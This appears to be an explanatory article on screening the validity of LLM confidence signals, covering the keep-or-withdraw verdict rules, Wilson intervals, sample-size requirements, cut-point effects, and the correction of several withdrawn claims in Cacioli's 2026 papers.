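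A model with six errors and an Fp rate of 0.03 is Uncertifiable. If it had the same six errors but withdrew 90% of several hundred correct answers, it would be Invalid.

Evaluators need to test calibration separately, because a Valid verdict does not mean that the confidence values are accurate as probabilities. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811, so its confidence ranked correct answers above errors fairly well. But its confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.331 on average, mostly because it was overconfident.

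### How to calculate the intervals

The usual textbook interval for a rate works badly here. If a model makes ten errors and keeps all ten, the interval runs from 1 to 1, leaving no room for the possibility that the model would ever withdraw an error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations and found that even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

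Cacioli uses the Wilson interval for the L and Fp rates. It contains every possible true rate *p* that is compatible with the observed rate *p̂* in *n* answers, in the sense that

$$(\hat{p} - p)^2 \leq \frac{3.84\,p(1-p)}{n}$$

where 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the number of standard errors for 95% confidence. Solving for *p* gives the two limits:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{3.84}{2n} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{3.84}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{3.84}{n}}$$

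The RBS contrast is a difference between two rates, so its interval combines two Wilson intervals. Let *W* be the share of errors the model withdraws (1 − *L*), and let the subscripts "lo" and "hi" mark the Wilson limits:

$$\mathrm{RBS}_{\text{lo}} = \mathrm{RBS} - \sqrt{(F_p - F_{p,\text{lo}})^2 + (W_{\text{hi}} - W)^2}$$

$$\mathrm{RBS}_{\text{hi}} = \mathrm{RBS} + \sqrt{(F_{p,\text{hi}} - F_p)^2 + (W - W_{\text{lo}})^2}$$

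*Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index* builds an interval for Youden's *J* in the same way. The RBS contrast is minus *J*, so its interval is the interval for *J* with the signs reversed.

Ten errors is a low minimum. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for single rates in small evaluations, but Arawjo's software reports no statistics for samples smaller than 15.

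These formulas also assume that answers are independent. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), repeated trials shared the same prompts and games, and intervals that accounted for this were typically about four times as wide as the Wilson intervals. Forty errors on slight variations of five questions are therefore much weaker evidence than forty errors on unrelated questions.

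### Two worked examples

Cacioli gave 20 models the same 452 questions and published the rates for each. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates imply these counts:

| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 327 | 19 |
| Withdrawn | 78 | 28 |
| Total | 405 | 47 |

1. Response dominance is 346/452 = 0.77, so there is no warning.
2. The Fp rate is 78/405 = 0.193, well below 0.50.
3. The L rate is 19/47 = 0.404, well below 0.95.
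4. The RBS contrast is 0.193 − 28/47 = −0.403. The Wilson interval is 0.157 to 0.234 for the Fp rate and 0.453 to 0.724 for the share of errors withdrawn. The upper limit of the contrast is therefore −0.403 + √(0.041² + 0.143²), or about −0.25.

No rate reaches its threshold and the whole interval for the contrast is below zero, so the verdict is Valid. The item sensitivity is

$$r = \frac{327 \times 28 - 19 \times 78}{\sqrt{346 \times 106 \times 405 \times 47}} = 0.290$$

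Withdrawing answers reduces the model's error rate from 10.4% over all 452 answers to 5.5% among those it kept, but a user would lose 78 correct answers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate but withdrew few answers:

| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 411 | 23 |
| Withdrawn | 17 | 1 |
| Total | 428 | 24 |

1. Response dominance is 434/452 = 0.96, which produces a warning.
2. The Fp rate is 17/428 = 0.040, well below 0.50.
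3. The L rate is 23/24 = 0.958, which reaches the threshold. But its Wilson interval runs from 0.798 to 0.993, and the lower limit would have to be above 0.90.
4. The RBS contrast is 0.040 − 1/24 = −0.002, with an interval from −0.163 to +0.039.

The verdict is Indeterminate. The item sensitivity is 0.002, and removing the withdrawn answers left the error rate at 5.3%, so the withdrawals did not filter out errors in this run. But 24 errors are too few to establish that the model generally keeps its wrong answers.

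### How many errors the screen needs

The number of errors limits the test of the L rate, however many questions the model answers. If a model keeps all *n* of its errors, the observed rate is 1 and the lower Wilson limit simplifies:

$$\frac{1 + \dfrac{3.84}{2n} - \dfrac{3.84}{2n}}{1 + \dfrac{3.84}{n}} = \frac{n}{n + 3.84}$$

The lower limit exceeds 0.90 only when *n* is greater than 34.6, so the minimum is 35 errors. With 34 errors, the lower limit is 0.899.

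If the model withdraws some of its errors, it takes more. Setting *p* to 0.90 in the inequality for the Wilson interval gives a general rule:

$$n > \frac{3.84 \times 0.90 \times 0.10}{(L - 0.90)^2}$$

At the threshold *L* = 0.95, the right-hand side is 138.3, so the minimum is 139 errors. The next table applies the rule to whole numbers of withdrawn errors. Its last two columns show roughly how many questions a model would need to answer to make that many errors.

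| Errors withdrawn | Errors needed | Questions at 95% accuracy | Questions at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 700 | 3,500 |
| 1 | 53 | 1,060 | 5,300 |
| 3 | 84 | 1,680 | 8,400 |
| 5 | 113 | 2,260 | 11,300 |
| 7 | 140 | 2,800 | 14,000 |

The last row has 140 errors instead of 139 because a model can't withdraw a fraction of an error, and withdrawing 7 of 139 would put the L rate just under 0.95.

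Gemini 3.1 Pro has already withdrawn one error. Even if it kept every later one, it would receive an Invalid verdict only after 53 errors, or about 1,000 questions at its current error rate.

The same shortage of errors affects other measures. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested one model's stated confidence on sets of about 100 images. On one set the model was 95% accurate, so it made only about five errors. The AUROC was 0.88, but its interval ran from 0.50 (chance) to 1.00. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna got nearly all of one set of exam questions right, so *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* could not assess whether their confidence separated right from wrong answers on that set.

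Evaluators can get more errors by asking harder questions. The verdict then applies to harder questions, and the model may treat easy ones differently.

### Why a pass requires evidence

A model can avoid all three failures even if its confidence is uninformative. For example, the policy described earlier, which keeps 80% of its answers at random, passed the old rules about half of the time. Its L rate is about 0.80 and its Fp rate about 0.20, both below their thresholds, and its RBS contrast is slightly negative in about half of the runs. The current rules require the whole 95% interval for the contrast to be below zero, which happens by chance only about 2.5% of the time.

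The table shows the rules' results for five invented policies applied to 400 correct answers and 40 errors, assuming each policy matches its percentages exactly.

| Policy | Fp rate | L rate | RBS contrast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | Invalid, blanket confidence |
| Withdraw everything | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | Invalid, blanket withdrawal |
| Keep 80% at random | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | Indeterminate |
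| Keep 70% of correct answers and 90% of errors | 0.30 | 0.90 | +0.20 | Invalid, inverted confidence |
| Keep 90% of correct answers and 50% of errors | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.40 | Valid |

A policy that keeps nearly everything is harder to identify than one that keeps everything. Cacioli simulated a near-blanket policy 2,000 times. The screen certified it as blanket confidence in 30% of draws with 40 errors and 91% of draws with 150 errors.

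With 40 errors, the lower limit is above 0.90 only if the model keeps all 40. A model that keeps each error with probability 0.97 will do so 30% of the time (0.97⁴⁰). With 150 errors, the same model meets the guard if it withdraws seven or fewer, which happens about 91% of the time. An evaluator with only 40 errors should therefore expect to miss most near-blanket policies.

Confidence can also vary meaningfully without tracking correctness well. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a later step, the models chose whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". For four models without extended reasoning, confidence ratings on a scale of verbal labels separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65. Their AUROC for predicting the later choice was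 typically 0.13 higher. Without comparing the ratings with an answer key, an evaluator who saw that they varied and predicted the model's next step might overestimate how well they identify errors.

### Choosing a cut point for numerical confidence

Models asked to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 mostly use a few values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on three benchmarks and found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its confidence ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 for 68.4% of its answers, though only 79% of those answers were correct.

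When the values cluster like this, moving the cut point slightly can reverse the verdict. Suppose a model gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, with these confidence values:

| Stated confidence | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 10 |
| 95 | 450 | 40 |
| 80 | 140 | 48 |
| 40 | 10 | 2 |

The same data give three different results:

| Cut point | Fp rate | L rate | RBS contrast | Verdict |
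|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | Invalid, blanket confidence |
| 95 | 0.17 | 0.50 | −0.33 | Valid |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.10 | −0.23 | Invalid, blanket withdrawal |

All three verdicts are correct for their cut points. At 50, the model would show users 98 of its 100 wrong answers. At 100, it would withhold two thirds of its correct answers. The AUROC is 0.71 at every cut point because it depends on how confidence ranks the answers. Most models in Cacioli's data also failed at 50 and passed between 90 and 95.

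Cacioli therefore recommends choosing one cut point in advance and reporting it with the verdict. If an application sends every answer with a confidence below 80 to a person, the cut point should be 80. Evaluators should also report the AUROC of the original values, since a model can rank its answers well and still fail at a particular cut point.

Trying several cut points and reporting the best result makes a false pass more likely. An uninformative signal passes at a single cut point about 2.5% of the time. With six independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass would be 14%. Results from different cut points on the same data are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but still above 2.5%.

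A median split, which counts the upper half of a model's confidence values as high, fails for two reasons. One is that many answers can tie at the median. In the example above, the median is 95, and 490 of the 1,000 answers have exactly that value. If those answers count as high, the split is equivalent to a cut point of 95 and the model is Valid, but if they count as low, it is equivalent to a cut point of 100 and the model is Invalid.

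Without ties, the median split labels exactly half of the answers low-confidence, however confident the model is. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right. If all 50 errors are in the lower half, so are 450 correct answers, and the Fp rate is 450/950 = 0.47. If all the errors are in the upper half, the rate is 500/950 = 0.53. The rate will therefore be close to the threshold of 0.50 whether the model's confidence is excellent, useless or inverted.

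Changing the scale may help more than changing the cut point. Dai and Wang found that, for every model they tested, confidence was somewhat more informative on a 0 to 20 scale than on a 0 to 100 scale. An evaluator who changes the scale has to repeat the screen, because a verdict applies only to the probe, task and cut point that produced it.

### What the screen adds to a test of *r*

An evaluator could skip the three rates and simply test whether *r* is greater than zero. For a yes-or-no confidence signal, the two approaches use almost the same information. If *p* is the share of answers that are correct and *q* is the share the model keeps, then

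$$r = -\mathrm{RBS} \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

For Claude Haiku 4.5, this gives 0.403 × √(0.093/0.180) = 0.290, the same value as before. The square root is positive, so *r* is positive exactly when the RBS contrast is negative. Requiring the whole interval for the contrast to be below zero is therefore nearly the same as requiring *r* to be significantly positive. Among the 20 models Cacioli tested with the keep-or-withdraw probe, the ones that were not Valid were exactly the ones whose *r* was not significantly positive.

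A test of *r* would therefore detect any signal that the screen does, but the screen also identifies the kind of failure. Models with an *r* near zero can fail in different ways that call for different responses. An evaluator might try a different probe with a model that withdraws nearly everything, collect more errors from one that keeps nearly everything, and stop using confidence to filter answers from one that withdraws them at random.

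With a large enough sample, the screen can also reject a signal that a test of *r* would accept. Suppose a model withdraws 9 of its 9,000 correct answers and 30 of its 1,000 wrong ones. Its *r* is 0.14, which is far from chance in a sample of this size, and most of the answers it withdraws are wrong. But its L rate is 0.97, so the verdict is Invalid. Anyone relying on its withdrawals to catch errors would still receive 970 wrong answers.

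## What confidence screening found and which claims were withdrawn

Cacioli applied the screen to 20 models available by April 2026. Each model answered 452 two-option questions in separate conversations and, after each answer, chose to keep or withdraw it. The questions came from tests of learning, metacognition, social cognition, attention and executive function. The screen classified 15 models as Valid, four as Indeterminate, and one, DeepSeek-R1, as Invalid.

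The table shows the rates the verdicts are based on. The last column comes from Cacioli's atlas, a separate dataset in which the same models answered MMLU questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| Model | Errors | L rate | Fp rate | *r* | Verdict | AUROC in the atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | – | 0.946 | 0.027 | Invalid | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 87 | 0.517 | 0.378 | 0.084 | Indeterminate | 0.582 |
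| Gemini 3 Flash | 22 | 0.909 | 0.028 | 0.078 | Indeterminate | 0.731 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 27 | 0.963 | 0.007 | 0.076 | Indeterminate | 0.745 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 0.958 | 0.040 | 0.002 | Indeterminate | 0.765 |
| GLM-5 | 20 | 0.800 | 0.007 | 0.322 | Valid | 0.697 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 | 0.864 | 0.002 | 0.308 | Valid | 0.728 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.307 | Valid | 0.712 |
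| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 0.404 | 0.193 | 0.290 | Valid | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 0.719 | 0.033 | 0.289 | Valid | 0.777 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 45 | 0.733 | 0.052 | 0.248 | Valid | 0.637 |
| Qwen3 235B | 42 | 0.667 | 0.088 | 0.227 | Valid | 0.621 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65 | 0.446 | 0.289 | 0.198 | Valid | 0.505 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 40 | 0.575 | 0.158 | 0.197 | Valid | 0.671 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 0.607 | 0.125 | 0.185 | Valid | 0.649 |
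| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28 | 0.857 | 0.026 | 0.157 | Valid | 0.806 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 49 | 0.694 | 0.134 | 0.149 | Valid | 0.651 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56 | 0.893 | 0.028 | 0.137 | Valid | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51 | 0.824 | 0.067 | 0.128 | Valid | 0.734 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 138 | 0.594 | 0.299 | 0.104 | Valid | 0.498 |

R1 got 446 questions right and withdrew 422 of those answers, or 95%. It kept only 24 answers, all correct. But R1 made only six errors, so 24 answers kept at random would all have been correct about 72% of the time. The result therefore does not show that R1 selectively withdrew its errors.

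The software also asked each model whether it would bet that its answer was right, and R1's bets did not fit its withdrawals. R1 both withdrew and bet on 37% of its correct answers. It bet on five of its six errors but on only 39% of its correct answers. That difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.036), but six errors are very weak evidence.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking each kept all but one of their wrong answers, but made too few errors to establish blanket confidence. The other two Indeterminate models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano, reached no threshold and narrowly missed a pass. Their intervals for the RBS contrast ran from −0.251 to +0.006 and from −0.219 to +0.009, respectively. Gemma 3 1B narrowly passed, with an upper limit of −0.012. When Cacioli added a sixth set of questions as a check, GPT-5.4 nano passed and Gemma 3 1B became Indeterminate.

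A model can earn a Valid verdict even if it withdraws very few answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro withdrew three of its 452 answers. All three were wrong, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, so it passed. But a user who relied on its withdrawals to filter out errors would still have received the other 27.

Reasoning training may shift a model's response style toward either withdrawing or keeping its answers. DeepSeek V3.2 withdrew 7% of its correct answers, while the reasoning model R1 withdrew 95%. In the Qwen pair, the Instruct model kept 73% of its errors and the Thinking model kept 96%. Two pairs of related models are too few to establish a cause, and the DeepSeek models differ in more than reasoning.

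### How often a verdict recurs

To test whether the verdicts were stable, Cacioli screened each model on 1,000 random halves of its questions. Only 6 of the 20 models received their original verdict in at least 90% of the halves. Gemma 3 1B was the least stable and kept its verdict in 27% of the halves. GLM-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3.2 kept theirs in 49% to 58%.

A random half of the questions contains about half of a model's errors. GLM-5 made 20 errors, so a random half has fewer than ten about 41% of the time, which is too few for the screen to calculate the RBS contrast. This would account for almost all of GLM-5's changed verdicts. Gemma 3 1B made plenty of errors, but its contrast was so close to zero that the wider interval from a smaller sample usually includes zero.

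This test is harsher than repeating the whole set of questions because each half has less data. It is also too lenient in one way, because every half comes from the same run. Nobody has repeated the keep-or-withdraw test. The one repeat for 0 to 100 confidence is by Cacioli, who reran GLM-5 after three months and compared 598 questions common to both runs. Correctness matched on 98.5% of them, but the confidence ratings correlated at only 0.71, and the AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.759.

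### How declined questions became confident errors

In one of the April 2026 papers, Cacioli reported that R1's confidence was strongly inverted (*r* = −0.80), meaning that the model seemed to withdraw right answers and keep wrong ones. The corrected paper withdraws this claim.

The April analysis included a sixth part of the test, with 72 free-text questions. Before each question, Cacioli let the model answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. R1 declined 71 times. It had given no answer to keep or withdraw, but the software entered its defaults, "keep" and "bet", and the grader marked the missing answers wrong. The published rates imply these counts for R1:

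| | April: correct | April: wrong | Corrected: correct | Corrected: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 24 | 71 | 24 | 0 |
| Withdrawn | 423 | 6 | 422 | 6 |

They reproduce both published correlations:

$$r_{\text{April}} = \frac{24 \times 6 - 71 \times 423}{\sqrt{95 \times 429 \times 447 \times 77}} = -0.80$$

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{24 \times 6 - 0 \times 422}{\sqrt{24 \times 428 \times 446 \times 6}} = 0.03$$

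All 71 of R1's supposed confident errors were questions it had declined to answer. The paper that introduced the test, also from April, had reported that R1 declined 98.6% of the free-text questions, so the information needed to catch the mistake was already public.

The free-text grading was also unreliable. The software compared strings, so it marked "ln|x| + C" wrong because the key was "ln(x)", and "(1+√5)/2" wrong because the key was "golden ratio". It also accepted 2.7141 when the key was 2.7183. The grader had recorded 168 errors across the 20 models, not counting declined questions. Cacioli found that 83 of these were correct answers and that the models had kept 80 of them, so the grading had created 80 more false "confident errors". Under a stricter regrade, the number of correct answers was 73 instead of 83.

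*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives independent evidence that such graders can fail badly. Moon compared a string-matching grader with one that used a language model. On 60 replies where the two disagreed, blind labels agreed with the language model 87% of the time and with string matching 10% of the time.

Cacioli dropped the free-text part from the main analysis. The remaining 452 questions have fixed options, which makes them easier to grade. But the public data do not include the models' replies to them, so nobody outside the project can check whether the software entered default values for these questions too.

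Cacioli credits two reviews by Claude, Anthropic's model, with finding the errors. Claude had also been used to design the analysis and write code for the April papers.

### A validation that used the same answers

The strongest claim for the screen was that its verdicts predict how useful a model's confidence is in practice. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this with selective prediction, in which users get only the answers with the highest confidence. It reported that AUROC was 2.81 standard deviations higher in Valid models than in Invalid ones, and that R1's accuracy fell from 85% over all questions to 11% among the tenth with the highest confidence.

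The 11% came from the declined questions. R1 had 77 answers at the highest confidence level, and 71 of them were declines. In the corrected data, its accuracy stays near 98% however many answers a user filters out.

The comparison between groups had a deeper flaw, because it used the same questions and the same keep-or-withdraw decisions as the screen. For a yes-or-no signal, the two measures are the same quantity on different scales:

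$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 - \text{RBS}}{2}$$

A model with an RBS contrast of +0.20 must have an AUROC of 0.40, so no result could have contradicted the claim that inverted models have a poor AUROC. The April paper added the betting decision to get four levels of confidence, which weakened this dependence but did not remove it. It acknowledged that the test was close to the screen, so it screened on one half of the questions and measured AUROC on the other. But both halves used the same probe, and both contained declined questions that counted as confident errors.

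The corrected paper reports selective accuracy only descriptively. If users see only the half of the answers with the highest confidence, accuracy rises from 92.9% to 96.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 94.7% to 95.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. To show that the screen predicts anything, an evaluator would have to use its verdicts to forecast results on new questions.

### The other withdrawn claims

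Several other April findings fell with the data or the classifications behind them.

| April claim | April figure | Why it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Item sensitivity is much higher in Valid models than in Invalid ones | Gap of 2.17 to 2.48 standard deviations, depending on the paper | The current rules require item sensitivity for a pass, so the gap follows from the definition |
| The indices form two factors, like clinical scales for over-reporting and under-reporting | Two factors explain 94.6% of the variance | The RBS contrast is just Fp + L − 1, and two other indices are near-duplicates |
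| Models behave differently when they commit before answering and when they judge an answer afterwards | 12 of 20 models | The "before" data come from the free-text questions, which need regrading |
| Verdicts are stable with 100 to 150 questions | – | With 226 questions, only 6 of 20 verdicts recur reliably |
| Models that pass with a keep-or-withdraw probe also pass with 0 to 100 confidence | – | Three Gemma 3 models do not |
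| Reanalysis of another team's data finds one Invalid model in 11 | Average AUROC of 0.624 | The results did not come from the data that team released |

The two-factor result is an artifact of how the indices are calculated. When one index is an exact sum of two others and a fourth is nearly identical to one of them, a factor analysis will find few dimensions in any data. The April paper also described the L rate and the F index as independent, with a correlation of −0.10, but the correlation in the corrected data is −0.65.

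The evidence also no longer supports a proposed short form of the test. Cacioli had found that 161 of 486 questions separated Valid from Invalid models, and suggested building a quick screen from them. Of the four models classified as Invalid at the time, only R1 still is. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking are now Indeterminate, and Gemma 3 1B is Valid. Cacioli had therefore chosen the questions by comparing the wrong groups, the same problem that affected the original MMPI's clinical scales.

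Many of these questions may also have qualified because of R1 alone. Suppose the test correlated each model's decision to keep an answer with the model's group. If R1 withdrew its answer to a question and the other 19 models kept theirs, the correlation would be 0.46 with a *p*-value of 0.04, enough for the question to qualify. R1 withdrew nearly all its answers, so many questions could have qualified this way. About 24 of the 486 would also have qualified by chance, because the April analysis did not correct for multiple tests.

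One April finding survived. Moving the threshold for the L rate anywhere from 0.93 to 0.97 still changes no verdict.

### Confidence from 0 to 100

The atlas covers 33 models that answered up to 1,500 MMLU questions each. Cacioli screened these data, a second set of 500 MMLU questions, and answers that Yang and colleagues released in 2024 for 11 older models on ten benchmarks. In all three datasets, the result depended heavily on the cut point.

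| Dataset | Invalid at a cut point of 50 | Valid between 90 and 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas, 33 models | 24 | 28 to 29 |
| Second MMLU set, 20 models | 9, with 7 more Indeterminate | 14 to 15 |
| Yang and colleagues, 110 combinations of model and benchmark | 94 | About half |

The median atlas model rated its confidence at 90 or higher on 91% of the questions. A cut point of 50 therefore puts almost every answer in the high group, including the errors, while a cut point of 100 puts most correct answers in the low group.

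AUROC in the atlas averaged 0.697 and ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemma 3 1B gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of the questions. The differences in AUROC between models are fairly reproducible. For the 20 models in both MMLU sets, AUROC correlated at 0.88 between the sets, although only 71 of the 500 questions in the second set also appeared in the atlas. The verdicts from the two sets agreed for 65% of the models at a cut point of 50, 80% at 90 and 90% at 95.

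Some of the passes between 90 and 95 mean very little. Gemma 3 12B was Valid at 95 in both MMLU sets, but its AUROC in the atlas was 0.505. It made 389 errors there, and with that many errors, even a very small difference between correct and wrong answers is enough for a pass.

The prompt can affect screening results as much as the model does. Yang and colleagues asked for confidence in 17 ways, and the share of Invalid results at a cut point of 90 ranged from 19% to 60% depending on the prompt.

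Default values also distorted the first version of the atlas. It reported an AUROC of 0.530 for GPT-oss-120B and presented the model as a distinct kind of failure. Of the model's 1,500 confidence values, 980 were defaults, and excluding them raises the AUROC to 0.800.

AUROC compares each correct answer with each wrong one, which explains the size of this error. Only about 35% of answers had a real confidence value, and this rate was about the same for correct and wrong answers, so both values were real in about 12% of pairs (0.35²). The other 88% were ranked at about chance. The expected AUROC is therefore 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.50, or about 0.54. The faulty value had also made the smaller GPT-oss-20B look better, so Cacioli withdrew the conclusion that training matters more than size.

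AUROC can rise without a model getting better at assigning lower confidence to its wrong answers. It rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, mostly because the newer model made fewer confident errors. Cacioli looked at 321 questions that the older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. The newer model answered 83% of them correctly, but its confidence in the remaining errors was only 2.7 points lower. On 32 questions that only the newer model got wrong, its average confidence was 91.

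The Claude Opus models changed differently. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798, and average confidence fell from 89 to 81 on errors both models made. Both changes would be expected if the newer model had become better at recognizing its errors.

The atlas also found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best on applied subjects such as law and medicine (0.750 on average) and worst on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). This ordering is reliable for the 33 models as a group but not for any single model. When Cacioli split the questions in half, a model's pattern across six subject areas in one half typically correlated at only 0.16 with its pattern in the other.

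### A pass on one probe does not predict another

R1's Invalid verdict does not apply to confidence on a 0 to 100 scale. In the atlas, R1 had an AUROC of 0.769 and was Valid at a cut point of 90. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking were also Valid at that cut point. By contrast, Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B were Valid on the keep-or-withdraw test, but their AUROCs in the atlas were between 0.498 and 0.565.

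Across all 20 models, item sensitivity on the keep-or-withdraw test had a rank correlation of −0.07 with AUROC in the atlas (Cacioli) and +0.07 with the second MMLU set. These correlations don't support using one result to predict the other, but 20 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, since the 95% interval around −0.07 runs from about −0.50 to +0.38.

Cacioli concludes that verdicts do not carry over between probe formats, but the questions changed along with the probe. Gemma 3 1B answered 70% of the two-option questions correctly but only 39% of the MMLU questions, so harder questions could explain part of the difference. Noise in the item sensitivity of models with few errors would also weaken the correlation. An evaluator would need to use both formats on the same questions to isolate the effect of the probe.

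### Seven small models

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* is the only one of these studies in which Cacioli fixed the hypotheses and screening rules in advance. Cacioli gave 524 trivia questions to seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The prediction was that at least four models would be Invalid at a cut point of 50, and all seven were. On average, 91.7% of the confidence ratings were 95 or higher.

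The values still contained some information. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and the models' average confidence correlated with question difficulty at 0.50.

These failures are less distinctive because most models in the atlas, including much larger ones, also failed at a cut point of 50 and then passed between 90 and 95. The study did not report verdicts at higher cut points, so its results don't establish whether the small models are worse. With an AUROC above chance, some of them could pass at those cut points. The data are public, so anyone could check.

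The study also used the earlier rules, under which a verdict of Invalid required only that more than 95% of answers fall on one side of the cut point. Two of the seven never gave a confidence below 50. They would still be Invalid, because they made far more than 35 errors and kept all of them. The other five kept 94.9% to 98.6% of their errors, so at least one was just under the current threshold of 95% and could be Indeterminate or even Valid. Preregistration prevented Cacioli from choosing rules to suit the results, but it can't correct a flaw in the rules. The study also cited the withdrawn gap of 2.81 standard deviations as evidence that the screen works.

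When the seven models had to express their confidence using ten verbal categories, accuracy fell below 5% in five of them. The models were asked to judge "the answer above" but not to answer the question first, which may explain the drop.

The verdicts agreed across random halves in all 14 combinations of model and format, much better than 6 of 20. But a model that nearly always gives the same confidence will get the same verdict from any half. Also, six of the 14 full-sample verdicts were "insufficient data", all with the verbal categories.

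### No independent replication

As of early December 2026, no other research group appears to have replicated the screen. The keep-or-withdraw test, the atlas and the small-model study all come from Cacioli, who also screened the independent data from Yang and colleagues. Cacioli settled several of the current rules after seeing the results from the 20 models, so the verdicts on those models show how they fare under the rules but do not test the rules themselves. A proper test would apply the same rules to new answers.

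The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) supports some of these findings. It identifies how confidence is measured as a possible reason why studies disagree, although some of its evidence comes from Cacioli's earlier papers.

Moon's study is more independent. It tested 12 versions of small open models with prompts that told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. With a threshold of 75%, the Tulu 3 models abstained on only 5% to 6% of the questions, although none of the 12 versions got more than 61% right when they had to answer everything. Some models in Cacioli's data similarly kept nearly every answer.

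Moon also found that a small change of wording could lead to abstention on nearly every question. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Moon did not test R1, but R1's 95% withdrawal rate might have been very different with another wording.
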